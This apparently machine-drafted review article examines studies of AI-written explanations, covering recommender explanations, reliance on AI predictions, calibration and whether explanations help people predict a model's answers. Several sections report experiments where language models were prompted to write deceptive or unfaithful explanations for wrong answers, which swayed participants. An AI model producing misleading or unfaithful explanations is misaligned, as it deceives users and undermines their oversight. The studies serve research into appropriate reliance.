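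GPT-4o wrote the texts in advance, and they were 60 to 68 words long. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,363 participants. These were their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement | None | Similar restaurants | Social | SHAP | Parameter-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The restaurant matched my friend's interests | 4.77 | 5.47 | 5.48 | 4.83 | 5.82 |
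| My friend has gained insight into why it was recommended | 3.27 | 4.91 | 5.12 | 5.45 | 5.71 |
| Transparency | – | 4.89 | 5.03 | 5.64 | 5.83 |
| Trust | – | 4.73 | 4.76 | 4.73 | 5.35 |
| Persuasiveness | – | 4.66 | 4.73 | 4.55 | 5.23 |

The first row shows how strongly an explanation can affect a rating of something other than the explanation. The recommended restaurant did not depend on the group, yet people who read the parameter-grounded text rated its match with the friend's interests more than a point higher than people who read no explanation. Some of this increase may be reasonable, since the text included information about the restaurant. But the similar-restaurants text did not describe the food or the setting, and the group that read it still rated the match 0.70 points higher than the group without an explanation.

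### Whether the ratings detected faithfulness

To produce the SHAP text, Leng and colleagues trained a separate model to predict ratings from restaurant attributes and calculated SHAP values for that model, so the text did not describe the recommender. Only the parameter-grounded text drew on the recommender's own weights, and it should have scored clearly higher on this statement if ratings of transparency measured faithfulness.

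Its lead was 0.19 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). The lead on "gained insight into why" was 0.26 points and was significant. It would be a mistake to conclude that the text gave people insight without making the recommendation more transparent, since the two statements mean nearly the same thing. The reported averages and standard deviations give these 95 per cent confidence intervals for the difference between the two groups:

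| Statement | Lead over the SHAP text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.19 | −0.03 to 0.41 |
| Insight into why | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Trust | 0.62 | 0.34 to 0.90 |

The first two intervals overlap almost completely. With 233 people in the SHAP group and 252 in the parameter-grounded group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 points or more. The survey also had twelve statements, so one modest result just below the usual threshold is weak evidence. We can say only that any advantage in perceived transparency was probably small and that the advantage in trust was clearly above zero.

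People may have trusted the more faithful text more because it matched what they had already read, so the lead in trust doesn't show that they recognised its faithfulness. This explanation fits the one restaurant whose texts Leng and colleagues print in full. Before the recommendation, every participant read an introduction saying that the two restaurants the friend liked offered chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere, and were suitable for lunch or dinner. The parameter-grounded text then praised the recommended restaurant for exactly these features. The SHAP text also mentioned the casual atmosphere, but added free WiFi, options for children and a lively bar, which were not in the introduction. Participants could therefore see that the parameter-grounded text fitted the introduction better without knowing anything about the recommender.

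The texts also differed in tone. Both called the restaurant a match for the reader's tastes, but only the parameter-grounded one ended with a sales pitch, "Don't miss the chance to savor a meal that fits your tastes". It was also the only one that was drafted and selected over several rounds, partly for how well it engaged people. The researchers therefore describe their results as a comparison of whole explanation strategies, and suggest that future studies vary the content and the phrasing separately.

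Uneven exclusions are another problem. The researchers recruited 380 people for each group, then excluded 15 per cent of those who got no explanation, 34 per cent of the parameter-grounded group and 39 per cent of the SHAP group. The remaining groups were similar in age, gender, race and experience with review sites, but they may have differed in patience or in how generously they rate.

A stricter experiment would give the same writing procedure evidence from a different recommendation and make sure the introduction fitted both texts equally well. If people still preferred the text with the right evidence, their ratings would be some indication of faithfulness.

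### Film recommendations from a simpler model

Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, came closer to such a comparison. Their film recommender is easier to read than the restaurant one. It describes every person as a mixture of five types of viewer, and each type has a rating from 1 to 5 for every film. The predicted rating is the weighted average:

predicted rating = Σ (share of type *k*) × (rating by type *k*)

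If someone is 60 per cent a type that gives a film 5 and 40 per cent a type that gives it 3, their predicted rating is 4.2. The prediction depends only on these shares and ratings. The recommendation also depends on chance, because the program drew three films at random from up to 20 with high predicted ratings.

The researchers had a version of the language model DeepSeek R1 describe each viewer type from its film ratings. It called one "The Epic Enthusiast" and another "The Dark Explorer". The same language model then wrote three kinds of explanation, each at most two sentences long, with nearly identical instructions about tone. Model-based explanations drew on the viewer types, history-based ones on films the person had rated highly, and combined ones on both. At a Belgian university, 326 students and staff rated three recommendations each, some of them without any explanation.

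People rated the history-based explanations as more transparent than the model-based ones, both about why the film was recommended and about how the system works. The differences were statistically significant but small. Manderlier and colleagues find this counterintuitive because they regard only the model-based explanations as faithful to the recommender's logic.

The model-based texts, however, conveyed very little of that logic. The prompt included the viewer types behind the prediction, but it told the language model not to mention their weights and to avoid linking the recommendation to a single type. One text recommended *Jurassic Park* for its "mix of epic action and deeper reflections on human ambition". Readers could not tell from this which viewer types had produced the prediction, and several participants complained that such texts could apply to any film or any user.

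The history-based texts may also be more accurate than the researchers allow. The recommender worked out each participant's mixture of types from their ratings of ten films, so different ratings could have led to a different recommendation. In that sense, past ratings drive the recommendation indirectly, even though the recommender doesn't compare a new film with films the person liked. The language model chose which films to mention without knowing which ratings had mattered most, so a particular comparison could still be wrong.

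Explanations made no detectable difference to how much people thought they would like the films (p = 0.64), but they had a large effect on the rated match in the restaurant study. This may be because participants in the film study were judging for themselves, had a synopsis, and already knew many of the films. In the restaurant study, people were guessing what a friend would think of an unfamiliar place, so they had little besides the explanation to go on.

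### Turning SHAP values and charts into text

Most models do not have readable weights, so developers first have to estimate which features drive the output, often with SHAP. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) describes XAIstories, a system by David Martens and colleagues (2025) in which a language model turns SHAP values or counterfactuals into short narratives. The XAIstories user studies covered outcomes such as how convincing the stories were, how likely people were to use them and how confident people felt. These outcomes concern plausibility and perceived usefulness, so a story could do well on all of them and still state a feature's effect in the wrong direction.

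In their own study, Truss and colleagues tested explanations of seven charts of the kind specialists use to show what drives a model's output. One was a SHAP plot for a patient's risk of death, and another was a heat map of a faulty circuit board. GPT-5.6 Sol received an image of each chart with some background on the model behind it, and explained how to read the chart and what it showed. Each of the 128 participants saw all seven charts both with and without the explanation.

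With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding rose most for the circuit board (0.53 points), one of the two charts people had found hardest to understand without help. An earlier study of 63 people, using explanations written by the older GPT-4o, found gains at least as large, of 0.43 points for understanding and 0.30 for trust.

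The study did not test whether people could read the charts correctly, and some results are reasons for caution. The gain was about the same for charts that explain a single prediction as for charts of the model's overall behaviour, although a single prediction reveals little about how a model works in general. Participants also spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with the text, and this increase could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the explanations, or the text may have saved them time on the chart.

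The texts also gave people reasons for trust that were unrelated to what drove the model's answer. The language model was instructed to include improvements in accuracy where available. For the circuit board, it wrote that such heat maps had helped inspectors find 93 per cent of defects instead of 82 per cent. That is a sensible reason to trust the system, but someone could accept it without understanding the heat map.

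Truss and colleagues point out that the chart may misrepresent the model and that the text may misrepresent the chart. They also acknowledge that logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. For high-stakes uses, they recommend testing whether people understand the explanation, whether they can spot errors, and how much they rely on the AI.

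## Whether explanations help people decide

People who read the chart explanations said they understood the models better and trusted them more, but nobody tested whether they would have made better decisions. Decision studies test this by giving participants cases with known answers, such as whether a student passed a course. Some participants see only the AI's prediction, while others also see an explanation. The researchers then score everyone's decisions against the known answers.

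To test whether an explanation helps people decide, a study has to compare people who see the AI's prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. An AI that is right more often than its users can improve their decisions without explaining anything, so researchers who used unaided people as the comparison group would mistake that improvement for an effect of the explanation.

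*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting or following incorrect AI recommendations. People can also under-rely on an AI by rejecting correct recommendations. Appropriate reliance means following correct recommendations and overriding incorrect ones. Because more reliance can be good or bad, researchers need to measure it separately for correct and incorrect recommendations.

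### How reliance can rise without improving accuracy

Suppose an AI predicts whether each of 100 students will pass a course, and 70 of its predictions are right. The numbers below are invented:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people follow | 80% of 70 = 56 | 86% of 70 = 60.2 |
| Wrong predictions that people follow | 60% of 30 = 18 | 74% of 30 = 22.2 |
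| Reliance | 74% | 82.4% |
| Wrong predictions that people override | 12 | 7.8 |
| Correct decisions | 56 + 12 = 68 | 60.2 + 7.8 = 68 |

With explanations, people follow more predictions, both right and wrong. They gain 4.2 correct decisions from the right ones and lose 4.2 from the wrong ones, so their accuracy stays at 68 per cent. They would have reached 70 per cent by following every prediction.

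For any decision with two options,

accuracy = p · r + (1 − p) · (1 − w)

where *p* is the share of predictions that are right, *r* is how often people follow right predictions, and *w* is how often they follow wrong ones. The effect of the explanations depends heavily on *p*. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, the same change in behaviour would raise accuracy from 76 to 80 per cent. If it were right half the time, accuracy would fall from 60 to 56 per cent.

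The difference between *r* and *w* shows how well people tell right predictions from wrong ones. In the example, it shrinks from 20 points to 12, so people have become more compliant and worse at telling the two apart, even though their accuracy hasn't changed.

### Explanations with different degrees of persuasiveness

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran an experiment of this kind with 320 people. Half judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course, from details such as study time and absences. The other half judged whether people in a US census earned more than a certain amount. For each task, one group of 40 saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and three other groups of 40 saw the prediction with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

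The prompt had GPT-4o give its prediction before its reasons, so the explanations were post-hoc. The predictions were right in roughly 67 to 69 per cent of the student cases and 72 to 76 per cent of the census cases. Each participant made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each, and then learned the correct answer. The explanations appeared word by word to discourage participants from skipping them.

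The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted before the study that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation among people in the same condition, and chance alone produces values of around 1.

The type of explanation did affect reliance (F(3,312) = 3.15, p = 0.03). In pairwise comparisons, people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03). The increase for persuasive explanations was just short of significant, and reliance appeared to taper off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. There was no evidence that explanations changed calibration, meaning whether people were more confident when they were right.

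The researchers then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. When people also saw explanations, their reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. This resembles the invented example and would explain why greater reliance did not improve accuracy. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, so a new study would have to confirm the result. The same applies to their finding that people took longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations.

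The study makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Across the two tasks, 80 people read each type of explanation. Even if their scores varied only through luck on the 20 questions, the study could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 5 percentage points.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Each participant saw each of these four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

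The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. This is why participants who saw only an answer followed Theta more often when it was wrong. The last column below applies the accuracy formula to a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, on the assumption that people would behave in the same way:

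| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct decisions in the study | Correct decisions if the model were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers reported no significant difference between the two. Sources made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. For a model as unreliable as Theta, sources alone gave the best results. For a much more accurate model, adding an explanation would probably help, mainly because people would reject fewer right answers.

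Participants also rated how well Theta had justified each answer. When Theta gave an explanation but no sources, they rated its justifications 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. A survey that collected only these high ratings would not have shown that half of the explanations defended a false answer.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who clicked found the correct answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in this study were real and mostly accurate, and the researchers warn that fake or irrelevant ones might increase over-reliance.

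Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so other features of those questions may account for part of the difference. Still, some participants described noticing the contradictions, so an explanation can help people reject an answer by exposing its flaws.

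### Arguments for wrong answers

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how much more a wrong AI verdict changes people's beliefs when it comes with an explanation. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict on the headline and could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it.

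GPT-3 wrote the reasons by completing both "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for every headline. The researchers could then show either an honest explanation (supporting the correct verdict) or a deceptive one (supporting the wrong verdict).

Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by 0.72 more. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Part of the difference may arise because honest explanations often confirm what people already believe, which leaves less to change.

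Deceptive explanations of false headlines were less convincing when their logic was faulty. The researchers counted an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the verdict. Invalid deceptive explanations led to belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones for false headlines, while validity made no significant difference for true headlines. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

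The smaller effects are less certain than they look, because the analysis treated all 11,780 ratings as independent even though each person gave 20 of them. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, which can probably write more convincing arguments for false claims.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, found that arguments can sway people even on matters of common sense. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and had GPT-4o argue for and against two answers to each, one correct and one wrong. It argued for "bedroom", for instance, because a bedroom is private, and against it because people may share one. The researchers then collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Averaged over their two sets of 50 questions,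 the ratings were:

| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Every kind of argument made it harder for people to tell correct answers from wrong ones, even when they saw both sides. Arguments for correct answers lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take this to mean that it is at most plausible and begin to doubt it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of respondents may have contributed to the results.

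### Effects on confidence

Explanations can also change how sure people are of an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence and calls the difference the calibration gap. If a model assigns its answer a 60 per cent chance of being right and readers assign it 85 per cent, the gap is 25 points. The paper also measures a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

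People generally overestimated how accurate the models' answers were, according to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers's university. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps between confidence and accuracy narrowed when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. An explanation can therefore help people judge an answer by conveying how likely it is to be right, without giving any information about what drove the answer.

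Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, studied confidence in a more subjective task. They asked 124 people to each classify three short news extracts as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The participants then saw GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence explanation or a longer one in three points, and classified the extracts again. The researchers compared the answers with the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to each publisher.

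Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7, and the rise was almost the same whether or not GPT-4o's label matched the publisher's. The share of people's answers that agreed with the publisher's label rose from 68 to 76 per cent when GPT-4o's label matched it, and fell from 26 to 18 per cent when it didn't. In total, 19 answers moved to the publisher's label and 19 moved away from it, so overall agreement did not change.

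A publisher's leaning is only a rough guide to the leaning of a single extract. Two trained researchers labelled the extracts, and one agreed with the publisher's label in 90 per cent of cases and the other in 82 per cent. So someone who abandoned the publisher's label after reading an explanation may have had a good reason.

People given the longer explanations changed 37 of their 186 answers, compared with 14 of 186 for people given the short ones. Their odds of changing an answer were about three times as high. The longer explanations came from a separate run of GPT-4o, which gave a different label for 8 of the 60 extracts. The gap in changed answers remained when the researchers left those extracts out. No group saw a label without an explanation or classified the extracts again without help, so the rise in confidence could come from the label or from taking a second look.

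### Where explanations have helped

The largest improvement comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI alone was right 60 per cent of the time. These were the participants' scores:

| Shown to participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 48.5% |
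| Prediction with probabilities | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations followed 89.2 per cent of the AI's correct predictions and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones. Both rates were higher than in any other group, and only this group outperformed the AI.

In the student and census tasks, by contrast, explanations didn't improve accuracy, perhaps partly because of the type of question. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the argument and look for a gap. A table of study hours and absences can't show for certain whether a student passed, however good the explanation is. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's argument that explanations help only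 when people can use them to verify the answer.

But being able to check an answer may not be enough. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier LSAT study by Jessica Bo and colleagues, in which help from a language model raised people's accuracy by 10 per cent. Even when the model was right only half the time, people did 4 per cent worse than the model alone.

Researchers can also train a model to write explanations that help. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people tried to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The researchers used people's decisions to build a simulator of how people decide, then used the simulator to train the model that wrote the explanations. Participants were right 63.8 per cent of the time with these explanations, compared with 50.2 per cent when they saw only the text. With five other kinds of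 explanation, they were right between 51.2 and 55.2 per cent of the time, so the improvement depended on what the explanations contained, not just on having one.

The layout of an explanation may matter as well. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 students to check solutions to school maths problems. One group read each solution as ordinary text. The other three used interactive versions, which showed the solution as highlighted steps, as lines of simple code or as a diagram that linked each quantity to the next. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong:

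| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The students' verdicts are difficult to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error. Someone who marked every solution as wrong without reading it would have scored 90 per cent, more than any of the four groups. The interactive formats may have made students better at finding errors or merely more suspicious. Whether students could identify the wrong step is better evidence, because being suspicious wouldn't help them locate the mistake.

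The paper reports the same test statistic for verdicts, wrong steps and response times, which is very unlikely to be correct for all three. No group saw an answer without a solution, so the experiment compares ways of presenting reasoning and can't show whether the reasoning helped.

Lim and colleagues found that the formats people prefer are not always the ones that help them find errors. They showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to maths, logic and factual problems in six formats, and edited some solutions to contain one error:

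| Format | Chosen as favourite | Errors located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Step-by-step chain of thought | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common of several chains | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

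More participants preferred the plan-then-solution format than any other, but participants located far fewer errors with it than with a simple chain of thought. The largest group said the series of smaller problems made errors easiest to locate, but that format had the most false alarms. Each person checked only one problem in each format, so these figures are based on few judgements. A false-alarm rate of 7.7 per cent would be two mistakes in 26 judgements, and 20.8 per cent would be five in 24. The difference in located errors between the chain of thought and the plan is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

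### Checking an answer and learning what drove it

An explanation can help someone check an answer without revealing why the model gave it. Suppose the heart-disease model that relies only on age diagnoses heart disease in another patient and cites a flat ST segment on his heart trace. A doctor looks at the trace, sees that the segment is normal and rejects the diagnosis. The explanation was useful because it contained a claim the doctor could check, even though the trace had no effect on the model's answer. A faithful explanation would have cited the patient's age, 62. The doctor could have learned from it that the model ignores heart traces, but not whether this patient was ill.

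In several of the studies, the researchers chose the answer, so the explanations could not have reported what drove it. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, and used the same wording for right and wrong answers. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 complete a sentence that already contained the verdict, and Palta and colleagues told GPT-4o which side to argue. In the two studies of error-finding, the mistakes in the solutions had been planted. All these texts still affected what people believed or decided, so an effect on decisions is not evidence that an explanation gives the real reasons for an answer.

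Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked how they understood its responses. Nine thought the responses gave a somewhat faithful account of how the system had reached its answers, some because a response cited sources and others because it worked through a problem step by step. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea.

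Lim and colleagues also asked people which step of a solution led most directly to the final answer. Agreement was low for all six formats, between 0.11 and 0.37, where 1 is perfect. People located almost every planted error in the chain of thought, but they agreed little on which of its steps led most directly to the answer (0.30). The researchers did not test which steps had influenced GPT-5, and they say they do not treat the solutions as faithful records of its computation. To find out whether an explanation conveys what drives a model's answers, researchers have to score people on how well they predict those answers, including the wrong ones.

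## Predicting the model's next answer from its explanation

In a prediction study, an observer reads a model's answer to one question, along with an explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. The researchers then ask the model the second question to check the prediction. Observers score points for predicting the model's actual answer, even when it is wrong, whereas participants in the decision studies scored points for reaching the correct answer.

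This way of scoring lets a survey provide evidence about faithfulness, because the predictions show how much observers learned about the model from its explanation. An observer who reads that the heart-disease model relied on chest pain and a heart trace will wrongly expect the same diagnosis for a younger man with those symptoms, while one who reads that it relied on age will suspect that the answer could change. Nobody has to judge whether the explanation is faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg argued people cannot do.

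### Why the test needs a baseline

In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations helped users predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, according to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026). The inputs have to be new because an explanation often reveals the answer it explains. For example, anyone who reads "he has heart disease because of his age" can tell what the model said about that patient.

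*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to explanations that language models write in their own words. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. The explanation is accurate about Morocco, but it misleads readers about GPT-4's other answers. They would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find in the city, and it answered the opposite.

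Chen and colleagues had language models write new yes/no questions related to each explanation. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test then decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied. The implied answer matched the model's actual answer 81 to 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and about 77 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5. Chains of thought did no better than post-hoc explanations.

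The researchers also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. The ratings had almost no correlation with how often the explanation led to correct predictions (0.01 to 0.02), although two people's ratings of the same explanation had a correlation of nearly 0.4. Each explanation was tested on only about ten new questions and implied an answer to little more than half of them, so the measure of correct predictions was noisy and could have hidden a weak relationship. A strong relationship would probably have shown up, so for these older models, an explanation's plausibility was a very poor guide to how well it helped people predict the model's answers.

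The figure of about 80 per cent is harder to interpret because nobody made predictions without the explanations. Someone who tosses a coin will predict half of a model's yes/no answers. Someone who knows the original answer and has some common sense will often do better. Chen and colleagues also counted only the questions to which the explanation seemed to imply an answer. To find out what the explanation contributed, researchers need to know how well the observer does without it:

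simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

A rise from 70 to 80 per cent and a rise from 90 to 100 per cent are both gains of 10 points, but the second observer no longer makes any mistakes. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

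The measure is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. It is 33 per cent in the first example and 100 per cent in the second. Zero means that the explanation did not change the number of errors, and a negative value means that the observer made more errors after reading it.

### People gained confidence but little accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. The first phase provided the missing baseline: participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed question, without an explanation. In the second phase, they saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, either a chain of thought or a post-hoc explanation. In both phases, they predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed question and rated their confidence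 from 1 to 5.

The researchers changed the questions in seven ways. Three language models each wrote new questions freely, and the other four methods each made one kind of edit, such as reversing a premise. For example, GPT-4 had said that you can't replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars, partly because the two have different shapes and weights. The changed question asked whether you could if someone altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

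| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Premise reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Context added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Word such as "all" or "some" replaced | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

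Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose by only two percentage points. The explanations removed about one error in twenty (a normalised gain of 0.020 / 0.386, or about 5 per cent).

Even this small gain may be due to chance. Hong and Roth report no significance test or confidence interval for it. People made 700 predictions in each phase, so the gain is about 14 more correct predictions. Each question appeared in both phases, so the uncertainty depends on how many predictions changed, which Hong and Roth do not report. A net gain of 14 would be statistically significant only if about 50 or fewer changed, for example 32 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. This calculation treats all 700 predictions as independent, but each participant made many of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

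Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and LLM judges. The table doesn't support "consistently", since accuracy fell for one type of question and stayed the same for another. Later in the paper they describe "modest and uneven improvements", which is closer to the results. Nobody saw the questions a second time without an explanation, so some of the added confidence, and perhaps all of the added accuracy, could come from seeing the questions twice.

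Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied to the changed question. One participant read that American schools have programmes offering free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations led people to abandon correct predictions. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

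The LLM judges' scores rose far more, by an average of about 15 points for GPT-4.1 and 31 points for the weaker GPT-3.5. But the judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to guess. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1's score rose from 66.0 to 80.9 per cent when it received GPT-4's chain of thought. Much of this gain came from guessing more often. The share of questions on which it guessed rose from 77 to 92 per cent, while its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 86.0 to 88.1 per cent.

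### Larger gains for model observers

Mayne and colleagues measured the normalised gain for 18 language models, using five other models or versions of the same models as observers. The 18 models explained their answers to seven kinds of question, each with two possible answers. Besides heart disease, the questions covered diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a bank customer would open a deposit account, and which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

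For most of these tasks, the researchers paired each person in a dataset with another who differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Using real records instead of inventing changes avoids impossible cases, such as a top executive on an entry-level salary. For the car dilemmas, they generated scenarios from a template. They collected 7,000 pairs in total, and each observer predicted the second answer with and without the explanation of the first.

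Explanations from all 18 models helped on average. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model explaining its answers | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

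The first two rows show the lowest and highest gains in the study. Very small models wrote less informative explanations, but there was no clear trend beyond a modest size. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did slightly better than the strongest commercial models of the time. More reasoning before the answer also made little difference.

Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the observers, who tended to expect different answers to slightly different cases. When the model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time without an explanation and 12 to 20 per cent with one. An explanation could have this effect by arguing firmly for the original answer, whether or not it gave the model's real reasons.

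### Swapping in another model's explanation

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would help observers predict a model's next answer as well as the model's own explanation did. They replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5. They also used only observers from outside the explaining model's family.

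One of their examples is an employee in her thirties with a degree, a low salary, an entry-level sales job and less than three years at the company. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Claude pointed to the low pay and junior job for someone of her age and education. In the changed version, she has three to five years at the company and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both answers correctly when they had the model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they had the other model's.

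Such clear cases were unusual. Averaged over each family's three strongest models, the results were:

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from swapped explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

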